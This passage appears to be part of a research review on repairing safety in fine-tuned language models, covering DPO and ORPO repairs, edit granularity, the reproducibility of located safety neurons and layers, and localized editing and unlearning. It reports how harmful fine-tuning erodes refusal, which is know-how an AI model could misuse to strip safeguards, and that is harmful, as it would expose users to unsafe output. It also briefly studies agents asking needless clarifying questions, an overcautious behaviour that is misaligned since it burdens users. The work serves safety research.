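Here $y_c$ is the preferred, safe answer to a prompt and $y_r$ is the rejected, unsafe one. The model in training gives an answer the probability $p_{\text{new}}$, and a frozen copy from before the repair gives it $p_{\text{old}}$. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to changes in these probabilities. At the start, the two models are identical and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the safe answer and halves that of the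 unsafe one, the loss falls to 0.63 with $\beta=0.1$. The model only has to favor the safe answer more than it did before, not copy it word for word.

DPO generally restored the most safety in Llama, except in versions damaged by LoRA or its memory-saving variant QLoRA. It also reduced Llama's utility the most but hardly changed Gemma's. Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO), the other method that uses pairs, also trains the model to imitate the preferred answer. It worked about as well as the supervised methods on most damaged Llama models. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that imitation makes a model overfit to the wording of the safety data, while DPO teaches it the preference behind the data, but they didn't test this explanation directly.

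Repair also worked better with 950 safety examples covering 19 kinds of harm than with 500 covering ten. With ORPO and the smaller set, one round of repair lowered Llama's share of unsafe answers only from 74% to 63%. In one case, LoRA training on the smaller set cut Llama's average score on four general tests from 77.5 to 55.8, probably because the model stopped following the required answer format. Some repairs made models less safe, mostly when the first round of training had done little damage.

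Zhang, Li and colleagues directly compared training methods and the number of weights trained only for damaging safety, not for restoring it. In Gemma, supervised training with LoRA raised the share of unsafe answers from 2% to 9%, and supervised training of every weight raised it to 51%. ORPO, with a LoRA adapter of the same rank, raised it to 80%. They conclude that the training objective matters more than the number of weights. But across the other three models, supervised training of every weight averaged 78% and ORPO 74%, so the conclusion rests on Gemma alone. The preference methods, including ORPO, also used a lower learning rate and trained on both a safe and an unsafe answer to each question, so the objective wasn't the only difference. Even so, the two LoRA results in Gemma show that edits of the same size can have very different effects.

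### Other differences between the methods

Each comparison included a method invented by the researchers who ran it, and that method always ranked first or close to first. This is common in the field. *Q-realign* (2026), which restores safety while compressing a model's weights, also ranks first in its own comparison, with an average harmful score of 7.64%, about five points below the next method. Researchers have usually had months to tune their own method, but they may run a rival method with its published settings on a model or dataset those settings don't suit.

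The training setup can greatly affect results for Circuit Breaker, a method that trains adapters to disrupt a model's internal response to harmful content. Behrouzi and colleagues measured an average attack success rate (ASR) of 27.1% with the original setup and 61.9% after they added harmful prompts from the collection used to train the other methods. They attribute the increase to poor generalization. Training settings poorly suited to the new data could also explain it, especially as the models ended up less safe than without Circuit Breaker training. SN-Tune might have similar problems, and Behrouzi and colleagues omit it from their list of training settings.

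The amount of safety training also differed. SLDR trains on 100 refusals for 20 epochs, so the model sees 2,000 examples, counting repeats. One-example tuning, in its original setup, shows the model its single example ten times. For SLDR, 30 examples were enough to lower the harmful score to 0.3%, but that is still 30 times as many as one-example tuning uses. The difference in safety may therefore come from the data, the two layers or both. SLDR's refusals also came from an extended version of the collection that supplied the main test prompts, though SLDR still kept unsafe answers below 2% on three other benchmarks.

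Behrouzi and colleagues varied how many separate updates NeST could learn while keeping the neurons and training data the same. The average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 1.5% with one update per layer to 0.3% with a separate update for every neuron. Comparing a large layer with a few neurons would therefore mix the effect of the number of updates with any benefit of choosing a better location.

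Differences in over-refusal could also distort all three rankings. None of the studies ran the same over-refusal test on every method. A method that refuses too readily would look safer, and its scores on database queries or movie reviews might not drop, because few of those prompts sound harmful.

### A fair test of granularity

The usual argument for finer edits is that coarse ones also change weights that the task needs. In their survey, Li and colleagues call layer-level granularity the main limitation of Safe LoRA for this reason, and present NLSR as a way around it. The argument is plausible, but testing it requires an experiment in which only the granularity changes:

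1. Damage several models with harmless, harmful and mixed data. Start every repair from an identical copy of the damaged model. Vishnubhotla and colleagues chose to study Safe LoRA partly because it works on a finished LoRA model, which makes the versions before and after directly comparable.
2. Train every repair on the same safety examples with the same loss and number of steps. Give each method the same number of attempts to find a good learning rate.
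3. Change only the region that training can reach, such as a layer, a set of neurons or a set of single weights.
4. Keep the size of the change equal.
5. Repeat each repair in several random regions of the same kind and size, as matched controls.
6. Measure safety with more than one judge, and measure utility, over-refusal and resistance to re-attack for every repair.

The fourth step is harder than it sounds. One layer of Llama-3.1-8B has about 218 million weights. A feed-forward neuron has 12,288, counting its incoming and outgoing connections, so a repair of the same size would need about 17,700 neurons, or 4% of the model's neurons. Matching the number of weights isn't enough, because a few weights can change by a large amount. The test should also limit the Frobenius norm of the change, $\lVert\Delta W\rVert_F$, and repeat the comparison at several limits. Low-rank edits can't match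 the others on every measure, because they change nearly every weight while training only a few parameters.

The random regions make it possible to separate the benefit of finding the right place from the benefit of using small units. For a granularity $g$, the benefit of localization is

$$B_g=\text{ASR}_{g,\,\text{random}}-\text{ASR}_{g,\,\text{selected}}$$

Suppose the ASR is 2% after training selected neurons and 3% after training random ones, but 5% after training a selected layer and 20% after training a random one. Training neurons gives the safer model, but selecting them lowers the ASR by only one point, compared with 15 for selecting the layer. A developer should then train random neurons and skip the search. Without the random regions for comparison, the same results would look like a success for finer localization.

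No study comes close to meeting all these conditions. The table compares the three studies with the NLSR experiment, in which Yi and colleagues transplanted either selected or random weights into a damaged Llama model.

| Condition | NeST | One-example study | SLDR | NLSR weight selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares several granularities | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Models damaged first | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
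| Same safety data and training | For three methods | No | No | Yes, with no training |
| Same size of change | No | No | No | Roughly |
| Random regions | No | No | No | Yes |
| Utility for every method | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

NeST comes closest to comparing different granularities in the same setting, and NLSR comes closest to using matched controls. The NLSR experiment showed that selected weights restore more safety than random ones. But it tested only one granularity, so it doesn't show whether whole layers or neurons, chosen as carefully, would have worked as well.

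Behrouzi and colleagues have most of what they need for a better test, including damaged versions of their ten models, a shared training set and a way to train any chosen neurons. They could run full fine-tuning and LoRA on the damaged versions, and also train random neurons from the same layers, with the same number of neurons and clusters. Task scores for every repaired model would show whether the smaller edits preserve more of what fine-tuning taught.

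## Whether the located safety region is the same each time

A random control can show that a located region works better than chance, but not whether a second search would find the same region. If two developers search the same model with different harmful prompts and get different weights, each may be editing weights that matter mainly for their own prompts. Such a repair might not cover kinds of harm missing from the search.

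Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested this directly. They propose that a safety region should meet three criteria:

- Reliability: changing the region changes how safely the model behaves. The change could be deleting the region, scaling it, or freezing it during harmful training.
- Locality: changing the region leaves the model's other abilities alone.
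- Convergent identifiability: searches with different safety datasets find the same region, even if each dataset covers a different kind of harm.

Earlier studies had mostly tested the first two. When Wei and colleagues deleted weights, for example, the rise in harmful answers tested reliability, and accuracy on standard tasks tested locality. Testing the third requires repeated searches.

### Ten searches of the same model

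Li, Su and colleagues reran four published methods with different datasets. Wei and colleagues' method selects single weights, using either SNIP or Wanda scores. SafeNeuron, the study's name for the search behind Zhao, Zhang and colleagues' SN-Tune, selects neurons that consistently rank near the top across harmful prompts. NLSR selects entries in LoRA matrices. SafeLayer, by Li, Yao and colleagues, selects a band of layers.

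For each of the first three methods, they used ten datasets. One came from the method's original paper, and the other nine were samples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of harmful questions with answers. Each dataset had 128 examples for single weights, 200 for neurons and 2,000 for LoRA weights.

They measured agreement by intersection over union (IoU). If $S_0$ to $S_9$ are the ten regions, then

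$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|S_0\cap S_1\cap\dots\cap S_9|}{|S_0\cup S_1\cup\dots\cup S_9|}$$

The IoU is the number of units that all ten regions contain, divided by the number that at least one contains. If two regions of 100 neurons each share 60, they contain 140 different neurons, so their IoU is 60/140, or about 0.43. Identical regions have an IoU of 1.

They also ran each method on ordinary instructions to find a utility region, removed that region's units from every safety region, and measured the IoU again. The ranges in the table cover different models and, for single weights, different region sizes.

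| Method | Unit | IoU | IoU without utility units |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP score | Single weight | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda score | Single weight | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Neuron | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR, Llama-3-8B | LoRA weight | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| NLSR, Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA weight | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| NLSR, Mistral-7B | LoRA weight | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| SafeLayer | Band of layers | No result | No result |

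The size of the unit doesn't explain these differences. SNIP and Wanda both select single weights, but when each selected the top 1% in Llama-2-7B, the IoU was 0.29 for SNIP and 0.57 for Wanda. Some of Wanda's advantage probably comes from its score, which depends partly on the weight's magnitude. That magnitude is the same for every dataset, so a very large weight tends to rank high whatever the prompts are about. A region can therefore be stable without having much to do with safety.

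Stricter selection made the regions less stable. As the SNIP region in Llama-2-7B shrank from 9% of the weights to 1%, the IoU fell from 0.42 to 0.29. With Wanda, it fell from 0.72 to 0.57.

### Why removing utility units lowers the overlap

The drop in overlap after removing utility units is more worrying for repair than the original figures. Suppose two regions share 60 neurons and each has 40 of its own. If 50 of the shared neurons and 5 of the unique ones in each region also matter for ordinary work, removing them leaves 10 shared neurons and 35 unique ones in each region. The IoU falls from 0.43 to 10/80, or 0.13.

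The IoU fell, which means that the neurons found by every search are more likely than the others to matter for ordinary work too. If utility neurons had been equally common among the shared and the unique neurons, the IoU would have stayed the same. An edit limited to the most reproducible part of a safety region would therefore also carry a high risk of side effects. This is consistent with Ponkshe and colleagues, who did not find a separate safety subspace.

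The IoU of 0.01 that NLSR reports for Mistral may come from how LoRA represents updates, rather than from the strong dependence on the dataset that Li, Su and colleagues take it as a sign of. NLSR looks for its region in trained LoRA matrices, and different pairs of matrices can produce the same update. For example, swapping two columns of the first matrix and the matching two rows of the second leaves their product unchanged but moves the important entries. If the researchers trained new matrices for each dataset, as the method seems to require, two runs could change the model in nearly the same way and still have an IoU near zero. Comparing the full updates would avoid this problem.

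### The failed reproduction of the safety layers

Li, Su and colleagues repeated SafeLayer's first stage, the comparison of hidden states, with nine new sets of harmful questions. In all four models, the gap between harmful and harmless prompts began and leveled off at about the same depths as before.

They couldn't reproduce the second stage, which sets the exact boundaries by scaling layers and counting how often the model refuses harmless questions that sound alarming. The original counting code wasn't available, so they tried a phrase search and GPT-4 as a judge. GPT-4 agreed closely with a human reader (kappa of 0.88 to 0.98), but neither method reproduced the published number of refusals for the unmodified Llama 2 model. In Phi-3, the upper boundary of the band seemed to be the last layer, although the published band ends at layer 15.

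The missing code could explain why the counts differ, but not why refusals peaked at different layers when they changed the questions and kept GPT-4 as the judge. On two new sets of 731 questions, refusals in Llama 2 peaked when the band ended at layer 16, 20, 24 or 29, while the published band ends at layer 14. In Llama 3, refusals peaked when the band ended at layer 13, 16 or 28, while the published band ends at layer 12.

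The safety region's rough location in the middle of the network is reproducible, but its exact boundaries vary. An experiment by Lee and colleagues also casts doubt on the boundaries. In each of the four models, freezing the published band did not protect refusal from harmful training clearly better than freezing the same number of layers elsewhere.

### How low the overlap really is

Li, Su and colleagues conclude that current methods don't reliably find a stable safety region that is independent of the dataset. That is fair if stability means an IoU close to 1, the ideal they set, but the regions agree far more than the raw figures suggest.

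Two random regions that each contain 1% of a model's weights would share 0.01% of the weights and together cover 1.99%, for an IoU of about 0.005. For ten such regions, the expected IoU is practically zero, so SNIP's 0.29 is very far above chance. Even NLSR's 0.01 on Mistral is well above chance, since ten random regions that each contain 20% of the weights would have an IoU of about one in ten million.

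A ten-way IoU is also much stricter than a pairwise one, so equally consistent searches score lower on it. If every search returned the same 60 neurons plus 40 that no other search returned, any two regions would have an IoU of 0.43, but the ten-way IoU would be 60/(60 + 400), or 0.13. By the same arithmetic, SNIP's ten-way IoU of 0.29 could mean that anywhere from 31% to 80% of each region was identical in all ten searches, depending on how often the other weights recurred.

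Nine of the ten datasets, however, came from one collection, PKU-SafeRLHF, so they were less varied than their number suggests. In the SafeNeuron results for Llama 3 with utility neurons removed, the IoU fell by only 3.3% when the last dataset added was another sample from that collection, but by 23.7% when it was the dataset from the original paper. Similar prompts thus gave similar regions, and more independent collections might lower the agreement further.

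To see whether the subject of the prompts matters, Li, Su and colleagues also built datasets that each covered one kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime. With SNIP and Wanda, two regions overlapped more when their prompts were closer in meaning, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77, compared with only 0.12 to 0.28 for SafeNeuron. The evidence for SNIP and Wanda is weak because five categories give only ten pairs, so some of the lower correlations could easily be due to chance.

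The location of the safety region also seems to depend on language. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) reports an overlap of about 55% to 60% between the safety neurons for French, Spanish and German, but only 30% to 40% between those for Chinese and Indo-European languages. A developer who searches only with English prompts may therefore miss many of the safety neurons for Chinese.

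### Whether different regions can work equally well

It is a problem for repair that searches find different regions only if some of those regions work better than others. Suppose a model has 500 neurons that can each strengthen refusal, and training any 100 of them is enough to restore refusal. Ten searches could return ten very different sets of 100, and all ten repairs would succeed.

Li, Su and colleagues suggest that the region may have no precise boundary, or that other neurons may take over when a developer freezes the ones a search has found. They also say that their results don't contradict the methods' reported successes. But they never edited the ten regions and compared the results, which would have shown whether the disagreement matters. Other results make it plausible that many regions would work. In Zhang, Yuan and colleagues' experiments with SLDR, for example, training the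 layers outside the chosen pair restored refusal almost as well as training the pair.

Circuit researchers have met the same problem, mostly on simple tasks unrelated to safety. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that the circuit a search returns may not be the only valid one. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) finds that circuits vary with the analyst's choices, but less than random circuits of the same size do (an instability of 0.27 compared with 0.42). However, the circuits were functionally uncorrelated, so they weren't just different descriptions of one mechanism. Different safety regions may be interchangeable, but this needs to be tested.

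Some of the disagreement also comes from the search method. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) compared the circuits found using four samples of 1,000 examples from the same dataset. One search method, CEAP, gave more consistent circuits than another, EAP-IG, and they were about as faithful. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that resampling the data changed circuits more than paraphrasing the prompts did. A better search might therefore find a more stable safety region in the same model.

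### Tests that found more stable neurons

Two other studies report much higher agreement. The older one, *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), compared each feed-forward neuron's activity before and after safety training and selected the 20,000 neurons that changed most, 3% to 6% of those considered. Copying the safe model's activity into these neurons recovered more than 90% of its safety score. Doing this for the same number of random neurons in each layer had no effect.

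Chen, Wang and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds, and the selected neurons overlapped by more than 95%. But every run used the same dataset and (IA)³, a training method that multiplies each neuron's activity by a learned factor and leaves the original weights unchanged. Every run therefore started with the same neurons and could only rescale their activity, which makes high agreement likely. The researchers note that they don't know how full fine-tuning would affect the result.

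Their transfer test is better evidence that the neurons have a general role in safety. They found the neurons with one dataset, but copying the safe model's activity into them also made answers safer on four other collections of harmful prompts. So a region can be useful beyond the dataset used to find it, even if a new search would return a somewhat different region.

They also found that about 15,000 neurons were important for both safety and helpfulness. When they gave these neurons the activity of a model trained for helpfulness, the safe model became more helpful but less safe. This is consistent with the sharp drop in IoU after Li, Su and colleagues removed the utility units.

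More recently, Behrouzi and colleagues tested the stability of NeST, which selects neurons with a linear probe. They used Jaccard similarity, which is the same as pairwise IoU. The table shows its average and range across ten models.

| What changed | Average overlap | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed of the probe | 76.8% | 63.3% | 90.5% |
| Collection of harmful prompts | 90.2% | 83.9% | 94.9% |

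Surprisingly, a new set of harmful prompts changed the selection less than a new random seed did. A probe with thousands of inputs can usually separate two groups of prompts in many ways, and the seed affects which one it finds. If both collections were tested with the same seed, the 90.2% doesn't reflect variation between seeds. Behrouzi and colleagues attribute that variation mainly to redundant neurons and neurons close to the selection threshold, which is plausible but untested.

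They also kept the harmless prompts the same, so any neurons that respond to topic or style instead of harm could be selected both times. Changing the harmless prompts would be a harder test.

NeST's figures are closer to SafeNeuron's than they look. An overlap of 90% means that two regions of 100 neurons share about 95. If ten regions shared the same 95 and each had five of its own, their ten-way IoU would be about 0.65, close to SafeNeuron's best result of 0.62. But NeST already contrasts harmful prompts with harmless ones, so it may be fairer to compare it with SafeNeuron's results after utility neurons are removed. Those were only 0.14 to 0.19, which would leave a large gap. Running both methods on the same ten datasets would show how much they actually differ.

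### How circuits move during fine-tuning

All these tests search a model at one point in time. To repair a model, however, developers often locate the region in the original and then edit a fine-tuned version. If fine-tuning moves the safety behavior to other components, even a perfectly reproducible search of the original could identify components that no longer control it.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tracked circuits in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B during full fine-tuning. They used 15 tasks, such as arithmetic, grammar and factual recall, but none involved safety. To measure how far a circuit moves, they estimate the causal effect $I$ of each connection on the output, before and after training, and add up the changes:

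$$\text{circuit distance}=\sum_{i\to j}\big|I_{\text{after}}(i\to j)-I_{\text{before}}(i\to j)\big|$$

They then scale the result so that tasks are comparable. Their second measure, circuit stability, is the rank correlation between the effects found in two searches of the same model, each using a different random sample of the task data. A value near 1 means that both searches rank the connections in nearly the same order.

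The table shows results for Mistral-7B, with distances in units of 0.00001. For the last two tasks, Chen, Chen and colleagues used only examples that the model answered correctly before training.

| Task | Distance, attention | Distance, feed-forward | Stability, attention | Stability, feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a repeated pattern | 1.65 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Reversing a list | 1.54 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
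| Recalling facts (FEVER) | 1.15 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Recalling facts (zsRE) | 1.20 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Resolving an ambiguous reference | 1.06 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

Attention components usually moved farther than feed-forward components and were less stable, though they did not move farther on the pronoun task. Circuits moved even when the model already answered every example correctly, but accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points in those runs, so some of the movement may reflect damage to the model's ability to do the task. Adding tasks to preserve during training increased the movement, while using more training data hardly affected it.

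Chen, Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit found in the current model is a poor guide to future updates, and use this to explain why updating only a located circuit often worked no better than updating random components. Their measure, circuit distance, supports a weaker claim because it doesn't distinguish between effects moving to new connections and existing connections getting stronger. Suppose three connections have effects of 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Training could change them to 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, which moves the largest effect to a new connection, or to 1.2, 0.8 and 0, which only strengthens the connections that already mattered. The circuit distance is 1.0 in both cases.

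Some of the apparent movement may also be noise. The attention circuits differed more than the feed-forward circuits between two samples of data from the same model, so they would probably differ more between two models even if nothing had moved. The distance between two searches of an unchanged model would be a useful baseline. The formula also adds up changes without dividing by the number of connections, which could explain some of the gap between attention and feed-forward circuits, since attention heads far outnumber feed-forward blocks.

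It is therefore uncertain how far the result applies to refusal. The closest evidence on safety is the transition depth that Lee and colleagues measured by lockstep patching. In Llama-3.1-8B, this depth was reproducible under the same conditions, but it moved from layer 15 to layers 27 and 28 when they repeated the harmful training with layers 0 to 17 frozen.

Repair can still work if the safety region moves somewhat. The neurons that Behrouzi and colleagues located in the original models could still be used to repair the fine-tuned versions. These neurons may have kept their roles, since NeST edits only feed-forward blocks, where Chen, Chen and colleagues usually found less movement. Alternatively, the safety training may have made up for any change.

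## Whether the place found is the best place to edit

Even if a search returned the same region every time, that region could be a poor place to edit. Many localization studies edit the component they found, see the behavior change, and treat this as support for two separate claims: that the component takes part in the behavior, and that changing its weights is the best way to alter that behavior. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that such an experiment doesn't show that edits work better where the localization is stronger, or that editing somewhere else would work less well.

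Most of the direct evidence is about facts rather than refusal. It comes from fact editing, which replaces something a model knows, and unlearning, which removes it.

### Causal tracing and fact editing

Hase and colleagues studied causal tracing, a form of activation patching that looks for the place where a model stores a fact:

1. The model completes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". In one example, it gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
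2. The researchers add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
3. They repeat the noisy run, but copy in the clean activity of a few neighboring feed-forward blocks at one token. The more of the probability this restores, the more information about the fact those blocks are taken to hold.

$$\text{tracing effect}=\frac{p_{\text{restored}}-p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{clean}}-p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

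If copying raised the probability to 0.5, the effect would be 0.499/0.922, or about 54%.

The editing method ROME changes one feed-forward matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer, for example that a university in Madrid is in Sweden. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, ROME edits layer 6 by default because causal tracing pointed to early layers on average. Hase and colleagues compared the tracing effect with editing success for each of 652 facts. At layer 6 the correlation was −0.13, so edits there did not work better for facts with a stronger tracing effect. In most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

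Those percentages slightly overstate the case because ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But those success rates also show that ROME could rewrite facts in layers where tracing had found little sign of them.

Tracing was more informative in a variant called Fact Forcing, where the edit must make the model give the correct answer despite the noise. Fact Forcing is closer to restoring refusal because it brings back a lost response instead of installing a new one. Even then, always choosing an early or middle layer worked better than following the tracing results.

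### Unlearning when the location is known

A localization method can also fail because it finds the wrong place. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) separated this problem from the question of whether editing the right place matters.

They first tested three published localization methods on 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. The goal was to make Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B forget a tenth of these and keep the rest. Each method picked 10% of the value vectors, which are the outgoing weights of feed-forward neurons, and unlearning could change only those. The score combined forgetting and retention over the whole unlearning run, with 1 as the best possible score. A random 10% scored higher than all three methods in both models. It scored 0.529 in Llama, where the methods scored 0.491 to 0.525, and 0.582 in OLMo, where they scored 0.508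 to 0.542.

They then built models in which they knew the right location:

1. They trained a model on the facts to be kept.
2. They chose 10% of the value vectors at random, froze everything else, and taught the model the remaining facts. Whatever it learned about those facts had to be in the chosen vectors.
3. They made the model unlearn those facts by changing either the same vectors or a different random 10%.

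Four unlearning methods, two models and two measures gave 16 comparisons. Editing the correct vectors did better in nine, about as many as expected by chance, and no difference was statistically significant (every p-value was above 0.3). With only five random seeds, the test could have missed a small advantage, but the averages on the combined score never differed by more than 0.007.

Standard unlearning methods use only the model's output or activity in one part of it, so they might not make full use of the right location. Lee, Hwang and colleagues therefore also trained the feed-forward blocks in every layer of Llama to match their outputs in a model that had never seen the facts. Training the wrong vectors achieved this about as well as training the right ones, so weights in one place can compensate for the contribution of weights elsewhere.

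The researchers knew where the facts were stored only because they had confined the training to that place, and ordinary training may store them differently. The comparison also covers forgetting and retention but not whether the facts return after further training.

### Where a fact is looked up and where it becomes an answer

The location of the edit did matter in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) when the search took account of what each component does. Earlier research suggested that a model recalls an athlete's sport in stages. Some feed-forward blocks look up the sport when the model reads the name and add it to the hidden state. Later components extract the sport and turn it into an answer.

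Causal tracing and similar methods, which Guo, Syed and colleagues call output tracing, score components by their effect on the answer and tend to select those that extract the fact. To find the lookup stage, the researchers trained linear probes to read the sport from the hidden state and chose the feed-forward blocks in the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest.

They then edited three models to change the sports of 16 or 64 athletes, training the same number of weights in each selected region. The lookup edits carried over best to multiple-choice questions, where the models gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than after any other kind of edit. To test relearning, they retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes and asked about the other half. This recovered about 20% of the forgotten facts after lookup edits, but up to 63% after edits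 chosen by output tracing.

As a simplified example, suppose a feed-forward block writes "basketball" into the hidden state. One attention head uses it to complete a sentence, and another uses it to answer multiple-choice questions. Changing the first head to produce "golf" fixes the sentence, but the second head still reads "basketball". Changing the feed-forward block fixes both. Editing only a few neurons or weights in the first head would be a finer edit, but it would also leave the multiple-choice answers wrong.

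The kind of localization may matter more than how fine it is. The successful edits covered whole feed-forward blocks, which are coarse units compared with those used in neuron and single-weight methods. They did better because they targeted the stage that supplied the fact.

However, the relearning result rests on one task. When Guo, Syed and colleagues changed every athlete in one sport, relearning was too easy to be informative, because the model could infer the answer for the second half of the athletes from the first half. On a set of general facts, no edited model relearned anything. Finding the lookup stage also took manual analysis, and refusal may not have an equally clear stage.

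### LACUNA and a known answer

Behavioral tests alone can't show whether an edit reached the weights that hold a fact. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* for examining the parameters as well. However, nobody normally knows which weights to examine.

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, solved this by deciding in advance where a model would store new information. The information was the email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's license numbers of invented people, whom they divided into six groups. Each group had its own random 5% of the eligible weights, and text about that group could change only those weights. Ordinary text could change all the weights. The models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, then had to forget people from three groups and remember people from the other three.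 Neither model memorized the data well when each group had only 1% or 2% of the weights.

Localization precision is the probability that a randomly chosen target weight shows stronger signs of editing than a randomly chosen non-target weight. Chance is 0.5, and a perfect method would score 1. The table compares three published unlearning methods with OracleGrad, a simple method for which Boglioni and colleagues specified the weights to change.

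| Method | Precision | Email text still reproduced, 1B model | Change in MMLU, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.50 | 63.2% | +0.1 to +0.4 |
| MemFlex | 0.50 | 36.8% | −1.5 to +0.6 |
| SimNPO | 0.51–0.52 | 17.7% | −30.8 to −25.1 |
| OracleGrad | 0.91–0.92 | 1.6% | −1.5 to +0.7 |

None of the published methods hit the target. AlphaEdit and MemFlex use localization to decide where to edit, but they hit it no better than chance. SimNPO doesn't localize at all and was barely more precise, but it removed much more of the information. With SimNPO, the smaller model's MMLU score fell by at most 2.9 points, while the larger model's fell by at least 25. Boglioni and colleagues describe this loss of general ability as slight, which is fair only for the smaller model.

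They next tried to bring the forgotten data back by training each model on personal data about other people, and counted how many of 100 people's details each model revealed within 200 attempts. For email addresses, AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked the most and OracleGrad the least. But for phone and license numbers, SimNPO did as well as OracleGrad, even though it missed the target weights almost completely. So targeting the right weights may help, but it isn't always necessary.

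Boglioni and colleagues conclude that precise targeting can make unlearning more robust. Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of location, because OracleGrad also uses a different training objective from the other methods. They would need to run OracleGrad on an equally large set of wrong weights as a control. Lee, Hwang and colleagues made that kind of comparison and found that the choice of weights had no effect. The two studies may still be compatible. Editing the wrong weights might be enough to suppress a fact but worse at erasing it, and the difference would then appear only after relearning. Adding a relearning test to Lee, Hwang and colleagues' experiment would test this.

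Side effects can also depend on how separately a model represents different kinds of knowledge, as well as on where it is edited. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, trained six small models on Wikipedia and varied how separately they represented biology and everything else. They then removed biology with three standard methods that used no information about how the models had been trained. At the same level of forgetting, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much other knowledge as the least separated one under two of the methods. Under the third, the advantage was only 1.3-fold and uncertain. This matters for refusal because the most reproducible parts of safety regions are also the ones most involved in ordinary work, and locating those parts precisely wouldn't separate the two functions.

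### Training only the located circuit

Chen, Chen and colleagues, who tracked how circuits move during fine-tuning, also tested whether a circuit is a good place to train. They trained only 800 weight matrices in Mistral-7B, selected from the circuit for a task. For comparison, in separate runs, they trained the whole model or 800 random matrices with the same balance between attention and feed-forward blocks. The goal was for each model to learn the task without losing its ability to answer science questions.

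Training only the circuit worked better than training the whole model, but no better than training the random matrices. The benefit therefore seems to come from training fewer weights.

The researchers suggest that localization works better for facts, which depend more on feed-forward blocks, than for skills, which depend more on attention. They tested this with unlearning:

| What the model unlearned | Whole model | Random matrices | Located circuit |
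|---|---|---|---|
| Biological knowledge | 68.5% / 46.7% | 71.6% / 44.1% | 73.6% / 45.7% |
| Continuing a repeated pattern | 87.3% / 32.4% | 95.2% / 35.9% | 95.5% / 36.7% |

Each cell shows how much the model forgot, then its score on the science questions. For biology, editing the circuit did better than editing the random matrices by about two points on each measure. For the pattern task, the gap was less than one point. The results fit the explanation, but the advantage is small even for knowledge.

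Making the circuit larger didn't help much either. On arithmetic, accuracy stayed between 71% and 76% for circuits of 500 to 4,000 matrices, and between 72% and 75% for random selections of the same sizes. Chen, Chen and colleagues report a benefit from localization only at 3,000 to 3,500 matrices, when the circuit covers nearly 80% of the available matrices and the method is close to training the whole model.

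A circuit found after full fine-tuning was a better guide to which matrices to train than one found before it. Using the later circuit is usually impractical, because the developer would have to complete the training to learn where to train. Restoration could be an exception, because the original aligned model already refuses harmful requests and its circuit may resemble the one the repaired model needs. Nobody has tested whether the original model's circuit would be a better guide than the damaged model's.

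### Local and all-layer training in five model families

The clearest test of both claims is in *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026), a study of AI agents that ask unnecessary questions. For example, a user asks an agent to send the draft addressed to Sam, and the agent asks which one the user means even though there is only one.

The researchers found a direction in the hidden state that separates asking a question from acting. Moving the state along this direction, at one layer and one token, turned 72% to 100% of the unnecessary questions into actions. Random directions changed at most one of 74 decisions, although the researchers tested them only at a lower strength. The direction they found clearly affects the decision in all five model families.

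They then trained two LoRA adapters on the same corrections, one in a band of layers around that location and one in all layers. To pass, an adapter had to do four things:

- at least halve the number of times a simulated supervisor had to intervene;
- at least halve the supervisor's total workload, which includes time spent watching;
- lose no more than ten of about 100 useful clarifying questions;
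- lose no more than five points on a small test of general ability.

| Model | Decisions changed by the direction | Local training, runs passed | All-layer training, runs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97% | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 83% | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 72% | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 95% | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | 100% | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Local training passed in four of 13 runs and all-layer training in nine. The direction worked almost perfectly in Mistral-Nemo and Phi-4, but training around it usually failed. Local training did better in Qwen, because all-layer training removed too many useful questions and made the model repeat questions the user had already answered.

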